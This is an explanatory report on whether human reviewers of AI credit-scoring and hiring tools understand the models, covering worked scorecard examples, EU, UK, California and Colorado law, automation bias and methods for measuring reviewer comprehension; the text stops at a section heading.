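# Human review of AI credit scoring and hiring decisions: whether reviewers understand the model

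## How loan and job applications reach a human reviewer

In human review of AI credit scoring and hiring decisions, an employee checks a computer model's assessment of an applicant. Lenders have used statistical scores for decades. Employers adopted them later, largely to cope with the volume of online applications. Laws in many places call for a person to take part in the decision, but this protects applicants only if that person has some understanding of what the model did. Such understanding is hard to establish, because a reviewer can feel sure of understanding a model and fail a simple test on it, pass the test and still miss the model's errors, or catch some errors and make no better decisions overall.

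In this report, the reviewer is the loan officer, recruiter or other employee who can accept or change the model's output. A score is the number, rank or recommendation that the model gives an applicant, and an explanation is whatever the reviewer is shown about why the model gave it. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the model's output. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, as when a recruiter reads a strong CV but rejects the candidate because the score was low.

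### A loan application

A loan applicant fills in a form with their income, debts and the purpose of the loan. The bank adds data from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records, and often the bureau's own credit score. The bank's model uses this information to estimate the risk that the applicant will default. The bank declines the application if the estimate is above a set cut-off.

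Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin interviewed people who do this work in Germany. According to their paper, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the bureau's score feeds a traffic-light model inside the bank. Green means immediate approval and red means immediate rejection. Yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who reviews the applicant's finances and makes the final decision. The front-desk employee can see the score but cannot overrule a clear green or red. There are exceptions. One adviser recalled assuming that people on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until a caseworker said to process the application manually.

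In 2025, 13 banks told the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, that people make the credit decisions with support from the models, except on small retail loans, which the banks often automate. The ECB published these accounts of the banks' own practice in *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) without assessing them.

Most of these banks also have tools that can break a score down into the contribution of each input. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes these tools as a way to monitor the model's performance, which is work for the people who build and validate models. The analyst with a yellow file may not see the same breakdown.

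### A job application

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence on hiring from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* volunteered to talk, so less careful ones may be missing. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person more than 800 hours.

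No person reads job applications in the early steps. Applicants first answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK, and a "no" ends the application. The rest take a personality test, play a skills game, answer written questions or send a CV, and a tool turns the result into a "fit" score. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a sequence in which the tool emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the others. A hiring manager then invites the top-ranked applicants and manually rejects the rest, without considering every application. Face-to-face interviews follow, and a person makes the decision at that stage.

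To find out what recruiters see, the campaign group Privacy International set up fake vacancies and candidates in early 2026 for *Humanless Resources?*, using free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The recruiter gets a match score and a few sentences on how the candidate fits the job. Manatal has an "AI Recommendations" tab that lists candidates with a percentage next to each (Privacy International, 2026, technical annex). Talenteria lets the recruiter set a cut-off score. Privacy International chose 6 out of 10, and candidates who scored lower were supposed to go into a "Reject" folder.

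The cut-off mattered because the same CV could receive different scores. In an earlier round, ten copies of one CV, sent to ten identical vacancies for a legal officer, scored from 5.5 to 7.23 on Talenteria. The written summaries did not help much. One described a candidate with under three years of relevant experience, below the seven-year threshold for a higher score, but the score beside it was 7 out of 10. Neither platform showed how it calculated a score from a CV. The recruiter could move a candidate to another folder but could not correct the score, so a colleague who opened the file later would still see the old figure. Talenteria told Privacy International that it has since changed its models and now lets recruiters replace the score. Manatal did not reply.

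### Three kinds of model

The oldest way to produce such scores is the points-based scorecard. The lender gives points for each answer on a fixed list of criteria and adds them up. The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that fits them to the records of past borrowers. In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a score of this type with twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999. Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that banks and consumers see the same score and that consumers can calculate it themselves.

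Ensembles of decision trees are newer. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the debt ratio is above 0.4 or whether the applicant has missed a payment, that ends in a number. An ensemble combines the numbers from many trees, often hundreds. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take a CV and a job description as text and generate a score, a ranking or a one-paragraph assessment.

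Banks still rely mainly on older methods to assess loans. HIIG found that German credit checks mostly run on fixed if-then rules and that adaptive AI is not yet widely used. Some of the employees it interviewed did not know which of the two they were working with. The ECB picked 13 banks that reported using AI, so its sample looks more modern. Ten of them used AI to score credit, mainly with tree-based models that often ran beside older tools, and none used generative AI for this. By the ECB's count, these ten were about 67% of the large banks with such a system in production, which implies a total of around 15 among the 110 or so it supervises. Newer online lenders probably use more advanced models. Undated conference slides from GLC Europe list logistic regression and scorecards for traditional banks, and tree ensembles and neural networks for "fintech" lenders. How many lenders use AI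 also depends on the definition, and it remains unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

Surveys differ widely on how many employers use AI in hiring. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) reports a poll in which 87% of hiring managers said they use AI in at least one stage of recruitment, most often to screen CVs. SHRM, a US-based professional body, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% worked in organisations that use AI anywhere in HR, and 27% in organisations that use it in recruiting. SHRM's figures seem the safer guide to formal adoption because its survey asked about whole organisations, including those with no AI. They may miss recruiters who paste CVs into a chatbot on their own initiative.

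Nobody has a good count of how many organizations use language models in particular. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many public agencies and smaller companies use general-purpose models without modifying them, but note that business secrecy prevents reliable statistics.

### A scorecard worked by hand

A small invented scorecard illustrates what it would mean to understand a model completely. Its two inputs are the number of missed payments and the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments.

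log-odds of default = −3 + 4 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.8 × (missed payments)

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the log-odds are *z*, the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For an applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and one missed payment, the sum is −3 + 1.8 + 0.8 = −0.4, which gives a default risk of 40%. A bank with a 30% cut-off would decline the application. Without the missed payment, the sum would be −1.2 and the risk 23%, so the bank would approve it.

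A loan officer with a pocket calculator can check every step of this calculation. The officer can also see at a glance that the missed payment made the difference, and tell the applicant. But the arithmetic does not show whether 0.8 is the right weight for a missed payment. After SCHUFA's switch, German consumer advice centres heard from people whose scores had fallen, some markedly, with no apparent change in their behaviour, according to vzbv (2026), the national federation of consumer organisations. These individual complaints don't show how often this happened. But someone whose score fell this way can add up all twelve items and still not know why the new points differ from the old.

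If the model uses 500 decision trees, each six splits deep, instead of a formula, scoring one applicant takes 3,000 comparisons. A loan officer could in principle follow them all and still not know the reason for the score. The bigger problem is that a missed payment no longer has a fixed weight. Each tree can make the effect of one input depend on several others, so a missed payment may add a lot to the risk of an applicant with high debts and a short job history and almost nothing to the risk of someone else. Any short explanation of such a score has to be an incomplete summary computed by some other method.

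Lenders do not always gain much accuracy by using a complex model instead of a readable one. On loans from the US platform Lending Club, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) got performance comparable to a large tree ensemble from readable models with only ten inputs. That is 88.5% fewer inputs than the ensemble used, which implies the ensemble had about 87.

Tracing a language model's score is practically impossible because the calculation runs through billions of numbers, none of which stands for "years of experience" or "missed payment". The model can produce a fluent paragraph of reasons, but that paragraph is more generated text, not a record of the calculation, and it may not match what drove the score. Many systems also pick their words partly at random, which may be one reason identical CVs got different scores in Privacy International's test.

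### When the reviewer comes in

In the most thorough arrangement, a person considers every application before any decision takes effect. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruiter who reviews all the scores, interview answers and CVs before deciding on each candidate. Some banks move closer to this for large or complicated loans.

Referral takes less staff time because the model settles the clear cases and people review only the borderline ones, as with the yellow light in German banks. Its weakness is that reviewers never see a file whose score is wrong but far from the cut-off. Suppose the bank in the worked example sends every risk between 25% and 35% to an analyst. The applicant at 40% falls outside that band, so no analyst will check the file. If the missed payment was a clerical mistake, the correct figure is 23% and the bank will have turned down a loan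 it should have approved.

In other cases, a person reviews the decision only if the applicant appeals. Some of the ECB's banks used "human in the loop" to mean an employee who explains credit decisions to customers on request. Many of the ICO's employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. Appeals can reveal wrongful rejections when applicants suspect them, but not wrongful approvals, because people don't appeal when they get a loan they should have been refused.

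Managers may not review applications as thoroughly as their employer's policy requires. In one ICO case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review all of them. The manager reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them, though formally every decision has been reviewed. The ICO says it frequently saw evidence of this pattern, with managers unlikely to review the scores or answers of people at the bottom of the list.

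### What there is to understand

A reviewer who opens the file may want to understand the process. Understanding it can mean at least three things, and a reviewer may well have one kind of understanding without the others.

The narrowest question is why this applicant got this score. In the scorecard, the debt ratio added 1.8 and the missed payment added 0.8 to a starting value of −3. Manatal and Talenteria put sentences beside a CV's match score that are meant to explain that score.

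A reviewer might instead want to know how the model treats applicants in general. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, whatever the debt ratio, and an applicant with one missed payment gets a loan only if the ratio is below about 0.34. Someone who knows this can predict the result for a person the model has not yet scored. On Manatal, by contrast, a candidate's score rose from 60% to 70% when Privacy International added a requirement for proficiency in one of the six UN languages, although the CV listed no language qualifications. Perhaps the software gave credit for a CV written in English, but nothing on the screen showed this, and a recruiter could not have predicted the rise.

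Reviewers also need to know where the model is unreliable. This matters most for overrides, and even a fully readable formula doesn't show it. Suppose a parent on leave has a monthly income of 2,000 euros for a year instead of the usual 3,000, with monthly debt payments of 900 euros and one missed payment. On the leave income, the debt-to-income ratio is 0.45 and the risk is 40%. On the usual income, the ratio is 0.30, the risk is 27%, and the bank approves. The formula has no input for parental leave, so an analyst who follows every term can still wrongly decline this person unless the analyst knows what the inputs leave out.

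It is harder to guess where language models will fail. Castleman and colleagues generated pairs of CVs in which one candidate had everything the other had and something more, and asked nine models to pick the better one. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, chose correctly in 96% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A recruiter who knows that figure can expect about one in 25 such comparisons to be wrong, but the figure doesn't show which one. Sometimes the problem is visible in the CV itself. Privacy International had ChatGPT write a generic CV for its technologist vacancy, and the result had a placeholder where the degree should have been. Both platforms still tended to score the ChatGPT versions above the CVs that people had written. A reviewer would have noticed the placeholder within seconds of opening that CV, but not from the list of scores.

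## What the law requires reviewers to understand

Most laws on automated decisions give the reviewer the power to change an outcome. Fewer require the reviewer to know anything about the model, and those that do rely on short phrases such as "properly understand" or "know how to interpret". The legal effect of human review also varies. The EU's AI Act requires it of those who use certain systems. Under European and Californian privacy law, a decision in which a person plays a real part is exempt from most of the rules on automated decisions.

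### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has the most detailed list of what reviewers should know. Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications or evaluate candidates, or if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except to detect fraud. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so an employer can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter make the final decision. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

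Under Article 14(4), the people who oversee such a system must be able to "properly understand" its "relevant capacities and limitations" well enough to notice when something goes wrong. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Finally, they must have the power to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

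Article 14(4) covers some kinds of understanding better than others. Understanding a model's "capacities and limitations" means knowing where it is unreliable, which is what a reviewer most needs to know when deciding whether to override it. Interpreting an output requires less. An analyst can correctly interpret a 40% default risk by knowing that about four in ten such applicants would fail to repay, without knowing what produced the figure. Article 14(4) does not require reviewers to be able to predict how the model would score another applicant.

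The duty is also weaker than it first appears. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to supply it in such a way that reviewers "are enabled" to understand it, "as appropriate and proportionate". Good documentation might satisfy this even if no recruiter ever reads it. Article 13 requires that documentation to include the system's tested accuracy, a figure like the 96% that Castleman and colleagues measured for one language model's choices between CVs.

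Article 26 requires the bank or employer that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. So if a recruiter misreads scores for a year, the misreading alone may not be a breach, and a regulator would probably have to show that the recruiter's training was inadequate.

### Human review as a way out of the rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment over the internet without human intervention. Companies can still automate such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract makes it necessary, but the person affected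 can then demand human intervention and contest the result.

Article 22 does not define human intervention, but the EU's data protection authorities did in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under those guidelines, the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision", should consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture. "Competence" is the only word in this definition about knowledge, and a loan officer could be competent to judge a borrower while knowing little about the model.

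In December 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling removed most of the exemption that the word "solely" had seemed to give credit bureaus, which calculate scores but leave the decision to banks. The case began after a bank refused someone a loan and the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

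The judgment depended on how much the bank relied on the score, not on whether its staff understood it. If a bank's loan officers follow the score in nearly every case, it falls under Article 22, even if they know every weight in the scorecard. The score probably falls outside Article 22 if they rely on it only a little, even if they don't understand it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. The change would affect when full automation is lawful and would add nothing to what a reviewer must know.

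The UK has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act names one factor to consider, which is the extent to which profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful. The Act also allows more automation than before, as long as companies tell people about the decision and let them challenge it.

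Most of the detail comes from ICO guidance. In its guidance on AI and data protection, which is older than the Act, the ICO expects reviewers to "weigh up" and "interpret" the recommendation, to consider the input data along with other factors, and to have the authority and competence to go against the model. The ICO's example of the recruiter who reads everything on each candidate suggests how much work this involves. How much the recruiter must know about the tool is less clear. Interpreting a match score of 7 out of 10 might mean knowing that 7 is above the cut-off, or knowing why the candidate scored 7.

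California's test is similar but puts knowledge first. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the three conditions, which apply from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it alongside other relevant information, and must have the authority to act on that analysis, including by changing the outcome. If a reviewer meets all three, the technology does not "substantially replace" human decision-making, and the business does not owe applicants the notices, opt-outs and explanations that the state's rules on automated decisions would otherwise require. The rules cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data.

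A comment on California's draft rules proposed a stricter test, under which the reviewer would also have to analyse a thorough description of the tool's decision-making logic, supplied by its developer, and have enough time and resources as well as authority. The California Privacy Protection Agency declined, reasoning in *FSOR Appendix B* that a duty to analyse the output already includes taking the time to do so. That is a fair answer on time, but it doesn't address the tool's logic, because a recruiter can spend an hour checking a match score against a CV and learn nothing about how the software produced it.

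Some businesses, by contrast, suggested that a reviewer should only need the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, without reviewing each result. The California Privacy Protection Agency also rejected that suggestion, though it said that reviewers need not look at "all" information. It called the test a "performance-based standard" and warned that a business cannot exempt itself from the rules by self-certification. It did not say what performance would show that a reviewer knows how to interpret a score.

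### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Governor Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). It replaced a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect, and it applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers a tool if its output "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as whether to hire or lend. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

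Influence of this kind is hard to observe, so the state's attorney general wrote a presumption into the rules adopted on 19 November 2026. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that it influenced the decision (adopted text quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence.

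The evidence can show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output, and had the reasonably necessary time, the authority and the subject-matter expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has departed from the output in a decision also helps. None of this evidence is about understanding the tool. The expertise is in the subject of the decision, such as what makes a good accountant. A hiring manager who doesn't know how the score works but has carefully read every CV is in a better position than one who understands the software thoroughly and relies on it.

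In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut it. The ICO's red, amber and green case would fall in between. The manager read the strong candidates' files, so the employer might have good evidence of review for them, but it would have almost none for the candidates in red, whom the manager rejected after a glance.

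Employers objected to this before the rules were final. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft went beyond the statute in several places. He urged the state to narrow the presumption and give employers at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that would not bind later decisions. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

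The law does address the reviewer's understanding of the model when a rejected applicant appeals. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* describes the statute's definition of "meaningful human review", under which the reviewer has information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the principal factors behind it. This comes closest of any of these laws to requiring that a reviewer know why a particular applicant got their score. But it covers only people who appeal, and the person who made the original decision may not have had this information.

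The adopted rules also require the employer to confirm an appeal request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in that review, as Staney reports. The ban presumably doesn't stop the reviewer from looking at the original score, since the review has to take that score into account. It seems to rule out pasting the CV into a chatbot for a second opinion or having one summarise the file. This prevents employers from using one model to approve another's output, but it also means the reviewer has to make sense of the principal factors without AI's help.

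The statute requires such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the adopted rules specify when a company can decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, so they apply to decisions about existing borrowers as well as applications.

For now, Colorado can't enforce any of this. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 the court approved the parties' agreement that Colorado may not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the rules' final adoption, according to the order quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. If the adoption on 19 November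 counts as final, the deadline is 17 December. Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final, so the deadline may be later.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that companies will not face penalties or investigation for alleged violations before the stay ends. The lawsuit may also have much less left to challenge. An article in the National Law Review points out that xAI mainly attacked the old law's duties on algorithmic discrimination, which the new law dropped.

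### Knowledge compared with power and time

| Law | What the reviewer must know | Power, time and process | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | The system's capacities and limitations; how to interpret its output; the danger of automation bias | Authority to disregard or reverse the output; training and support | Whether provider and user meet their duties for a high-risk system |
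| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Enough to be "competent" to change the decision | Authority; consideration of all relevant data | Whether the decision counts as solely automated |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with ICO guidance | How to interpret the recommendation; enough to be competent to go against it | Authority; consideration of input data and other factors | Whether the decision counts as solely automated |
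| California (from 1 January 2027) | How to interpret and use the output | Authority; analysis of the output and other relevant information | Whether the rules on automated decisions apply |
| Colorado, original decision (from 1 January 2027) | The subject matter of the decision | Independent review; reasonable time; authority | Whether the employer can rebut the presumption |
| Colorado, appeal (from 1 January 2027) | The output's intended use, limitations and principal factors | No help from AI; 45 days to finish | Whether the applicant gets a "meaningful" review |

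The column on power is much more concrete than the one on knowledge. An inspector can check whether a recruiter had permission to change a score, or how many minutes each file was open. None of these texts specifies how much a reviewer must understand or how to test that understanding, although some tests researchers use could be used for this.

### Reasons owed to the applicant

Other rules require a company to explain a decision to the person it affects, which might seem to guarantee that someone there understands the model.

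The oldest of these laws is the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. For the invented applicant with a 40% default risk, the reasons would be the high debt-to-income ratio and the missed payment.

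The duty still applied in 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would let a lender that sends the federal notice skip most of the state disclosure if the notice also covers the applicant's state rights and how to get more information about the tool. No federal law gives rejected job applicants a general right to reasons.

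A lender can read the reasons for a score directly from a scorecard's formula, but for an ensemble of 500 trees it needs a feature attribution, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered the score. Any errors in the attribution carry over into the reasons given in the letter to the applicant.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held (C-203/22) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

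This last option is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the application would have changed the outcome. In the worked example, it would say that the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payment. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it must report what really drove the output. An explanation written by a language model might read fluently without meeting this requirement.

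Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies to high-risk systems in both hiring and credit, where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Under Colorado's August draft, a company would break the law if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the tool's influence on an adverse decision. If a score was among those reasons, the company would have to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it.

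These duties all fall on the company, and software can draft the letter. A lender could therefore send every declined applicant a correct list of reasons without the analyst who handled the file ever seeing it.

Still, the applicant may make better use of the reasons than the analyst would. The parent on leave from the earlier example would receive a notice that debts were too high relative to income. The notice would describe the calculation accurately but omit that the income was temporarily low. The parent would notice this problem at once, while the analyst might not know about the leave.

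### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, doubts that rules on human oversight protect people. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) covers 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful", often with the help of explanations. Green found that all of them assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice, and explanations do not reliably help.

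Green's second and more damaging objection is that if reviewers can't catch errors, a rule requiring human review does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe. An agency can buy a questionable tool and answer critics by pointing to the official who signs off on its results. When something goes wrong, the vendor can blame that official, who had little chance of noticing the problem.

Green wrote about governments, which differ in some respects from banks and employers. A bank loses money on bad loans, so it has its own reason to check its model. It has less reason to worry about good applicants it wrongly declined, since it never sees what they would have repaid. But the argument about legitimacy applies to private companies at least as well. In California, a business that can show it has a qualified reviewer is exempt from the rules altogether. Commenters warned the California Privacy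 Protection Agency of this danger, saying that companies had used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms.

Review can also serve purposes other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that a person might have in an automated system, including correcting mistakes, giving reasons for the decision, treating the applicant with dignity, slowing the process down, and being accountable for the result. On this view, Green's finding that review often fails to correct mistakes does not settle whether review is worth having.

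Another argument is based on empathy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy it matters that people who judge others can be judged in the same way. A loan officer may one day apply for a loan, and a recruiter for a job, but a model can't be in that position, however accurate it is.

The empathy argument is probably the stronger of these replies, because it doesn't depend on the reviewer understanding the model. The caseworker in HIIG's interviews who said to process a parent's mortgage application manually needed to understand parental leave, not the scoring system. Accountability does require understanding the model, because it makes little sense to hold an analyst responsible for following a wrong score if the analyst had no way to see that it was wrong. Green's complaint was that an analyst in that position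 is just somebody to blame.

Neither reply shows that review will catch the model's mistakes, which Article 14 of the AI Act assumes. Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public could review both. None of the laws in the table requires this much.

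### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Suppose a rejected applicant suspects that the recruiter simply followed the score. To prove it, the applicant would have to show that the recruiter would have decided differently without the score, and nobody observed that decision. The recruiter's agreement with the model doesn't prove it, because a recruiter who judged independently would also agree with the model when it was right. Asking the recruiter may not help either, because someone influenced by automation bias can sincerely believe that they made up their own mind.

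Records of many decisions are better evidence, but they can also mislead. Suppose an analyst reviews 200 loan files, follows the model in 190 and overrides it in 10. If the model was wrong only in those 10, the analyst made no mistakes. If it was also wrong in 30 others, the analyst missed 30 errors. The bank's log would show a 95% agreement rate in both cases. To tell them apart, a court would need to know which scores were wrong, and there is usually no way to find that out for people who never got the loan.

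The AI Act sets a low requirement: reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk itself. They also point out that the duty falls mainly on the provider, although the bias can come from the workplace as well as the system's design. A bank that gives analysts two minutes per file may cause more of it than the software does. If an analyst then approves a bad score, the bank and the provider each have grounds to blame the other. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards under the Act to draw on research into how people use such systems.

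In California, commenters asked for a definition of human involvement that would deal with automation bias directly. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that other laws already prohibit unlawful discrimination. But automation bias and discrimination are different problems, because a recruiter who accepts every faulty score, whoever the candidate is, might not be discriminating against anybody.

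Neither the SCHUFA judgment nor Colorado's presumption requires anyone to prove what a reviewer was thinking. The Court of Justice looked at the bank's pattern of decisions, and Colorado's presumption depends on whether the decision-maker saw the score. Colorado also shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which has the records.

But both rules are about the score's influence, which is not necessarily bias, because a good score should influence a decision. Reviewers should follow the model where it is right and override it where it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Neither rule distinguishes this from blind agreement. Staney notes that Colorado's presumption only settles whether the law covers the tool. Because a decision against the score counts in the employer's favour as rebuttal evidence, a cautious company might encourage a few overrides for the record, even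 if its recruiters had no reason to think those scores were wrong.

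## How comprehension can be measured

A bank that wants to know whether its analysts understand a credit model can ask them, test them, or look at what they do with the scores. These methods often give different results, partly because understanding a model involves several abilities. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a framework by Speith and colleagues that lists six: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. A loan officer who reviews a model's decisions needs to be able to assess its output, but doesn't need to be able to design a model.

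The invented scorecard works well as a test because anyone can work out the right answers. It calculates the log-odds of default as −3 + 4 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.8 × (missed payments), and the bank declines anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 30%.

### Self-ratings

The easiest way to measure comprehension is to ask reviewers whether they understand. A bank could show an analyst an applicant's score and the reasons for it, then have the analyst rate the statement "I understand why the model gave this applicant a 40% risk" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) used a similar statement, "I understood the information presented in this explanation." The analyst's average rating across several such statements measures perceived understanding.

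Perceived understanding matters because people who feel lost may ask for help and people who feel sure may stop checking. But it is a poor measure of actual understanding. Labarta and colleagues tested people on heatmaps showing which parts of a picture an image classifier had relied on. On average, participants were 73% confident but got only 51% of the answers right.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard on bias in a job-matching tool and tested their understanding of it. People who were already familiar with fairness statistics felt they understood the dashboard better (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match). But the correlation between how well people felt they understood it and their test scores was only 0.26. A recruiter who has used many dashboards may well feel comfortable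 with a new one without knowing what its numbers mean.

To find overconfident people, Verheyden and colleagues put both results on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted:

gap = (self-rating − 1) / 6 − (test points / maximum points)

An analyst with a self-rating of 6 and a test score of 5 out of 12.5 points has a gap of 0.83 − 0.40 = 0.43. The formula is useful for comparing people, but the number itself means little because someone who ticks 6 out of 7 isn't predicting a test score of 83%. Asking the analyst to guess how many answers were right would be cleaner.

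### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new case. They might be asked, "This applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.50 and no missed payments. Will the model approve the loan?" The log-odds are −1, which is a risk of 27%, so the answer is yes. An analyst who knows only that more debt raises the predicted risk would probably say no.

The tester has to hide the model's output so that people can't read off the answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each participant 20 practice cases with feedback and then 20 test cases without it. The score is the share of test cases for which the participant correctly predicted the model's output.

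That share can mislead if one output is much more common than the other. If the model approves 75% of applicants, someone who says "approve" every time, without opening a file, will be right 75% of the time. The usual remedy is to correct for chance:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If guessing predicts 75% of a model's outputs correctly, a reviewer who predicts 80% correctly scores (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.20. On this scale, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so the reviewer's 80% is only a small improvement on guessing.

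The score depends on what counts as guessing. Someone who says "approve" at random three quarters of the time would be right in 62.5% of cases, and against that baseline the same reviewer scores 0.47. The stricter baseline of saying "approve" every time is the better choice here, because it takes no knowledge of the individual applicants. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using equal numbers of both outputs, which fixed chance at 50%.

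Luck also matters in a short test. With 20 cases and a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, about 13% of people who only guess will get 13 or more right, and fewer than 1% will get 16 or more.

Forward simulation is a weaker test in lending than in the laboratory, because the outputs of credit models mostly match common sense and an experienced loan officer can predict many of them just by judging the applicant. Baer and colleagues prevented this by using abstract curves that nobody had intuitions about. A bank could instead include cases where the model's output contradicts common sense, such as the parent on leave. An analyst who predicts that the model will decline this parent knows something about the model, but the prediction doesn't show whether the analyst also thinks the decision is wrong.

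With some tools, no reviewer could get a perfect score for predicting the output. Talenteria gave Privacy International's identical CVs scores both above and below 6, so with a cut-off of 6, nobody could have reliably predicted whether a given copy would pass.

### What-if questions and rankings

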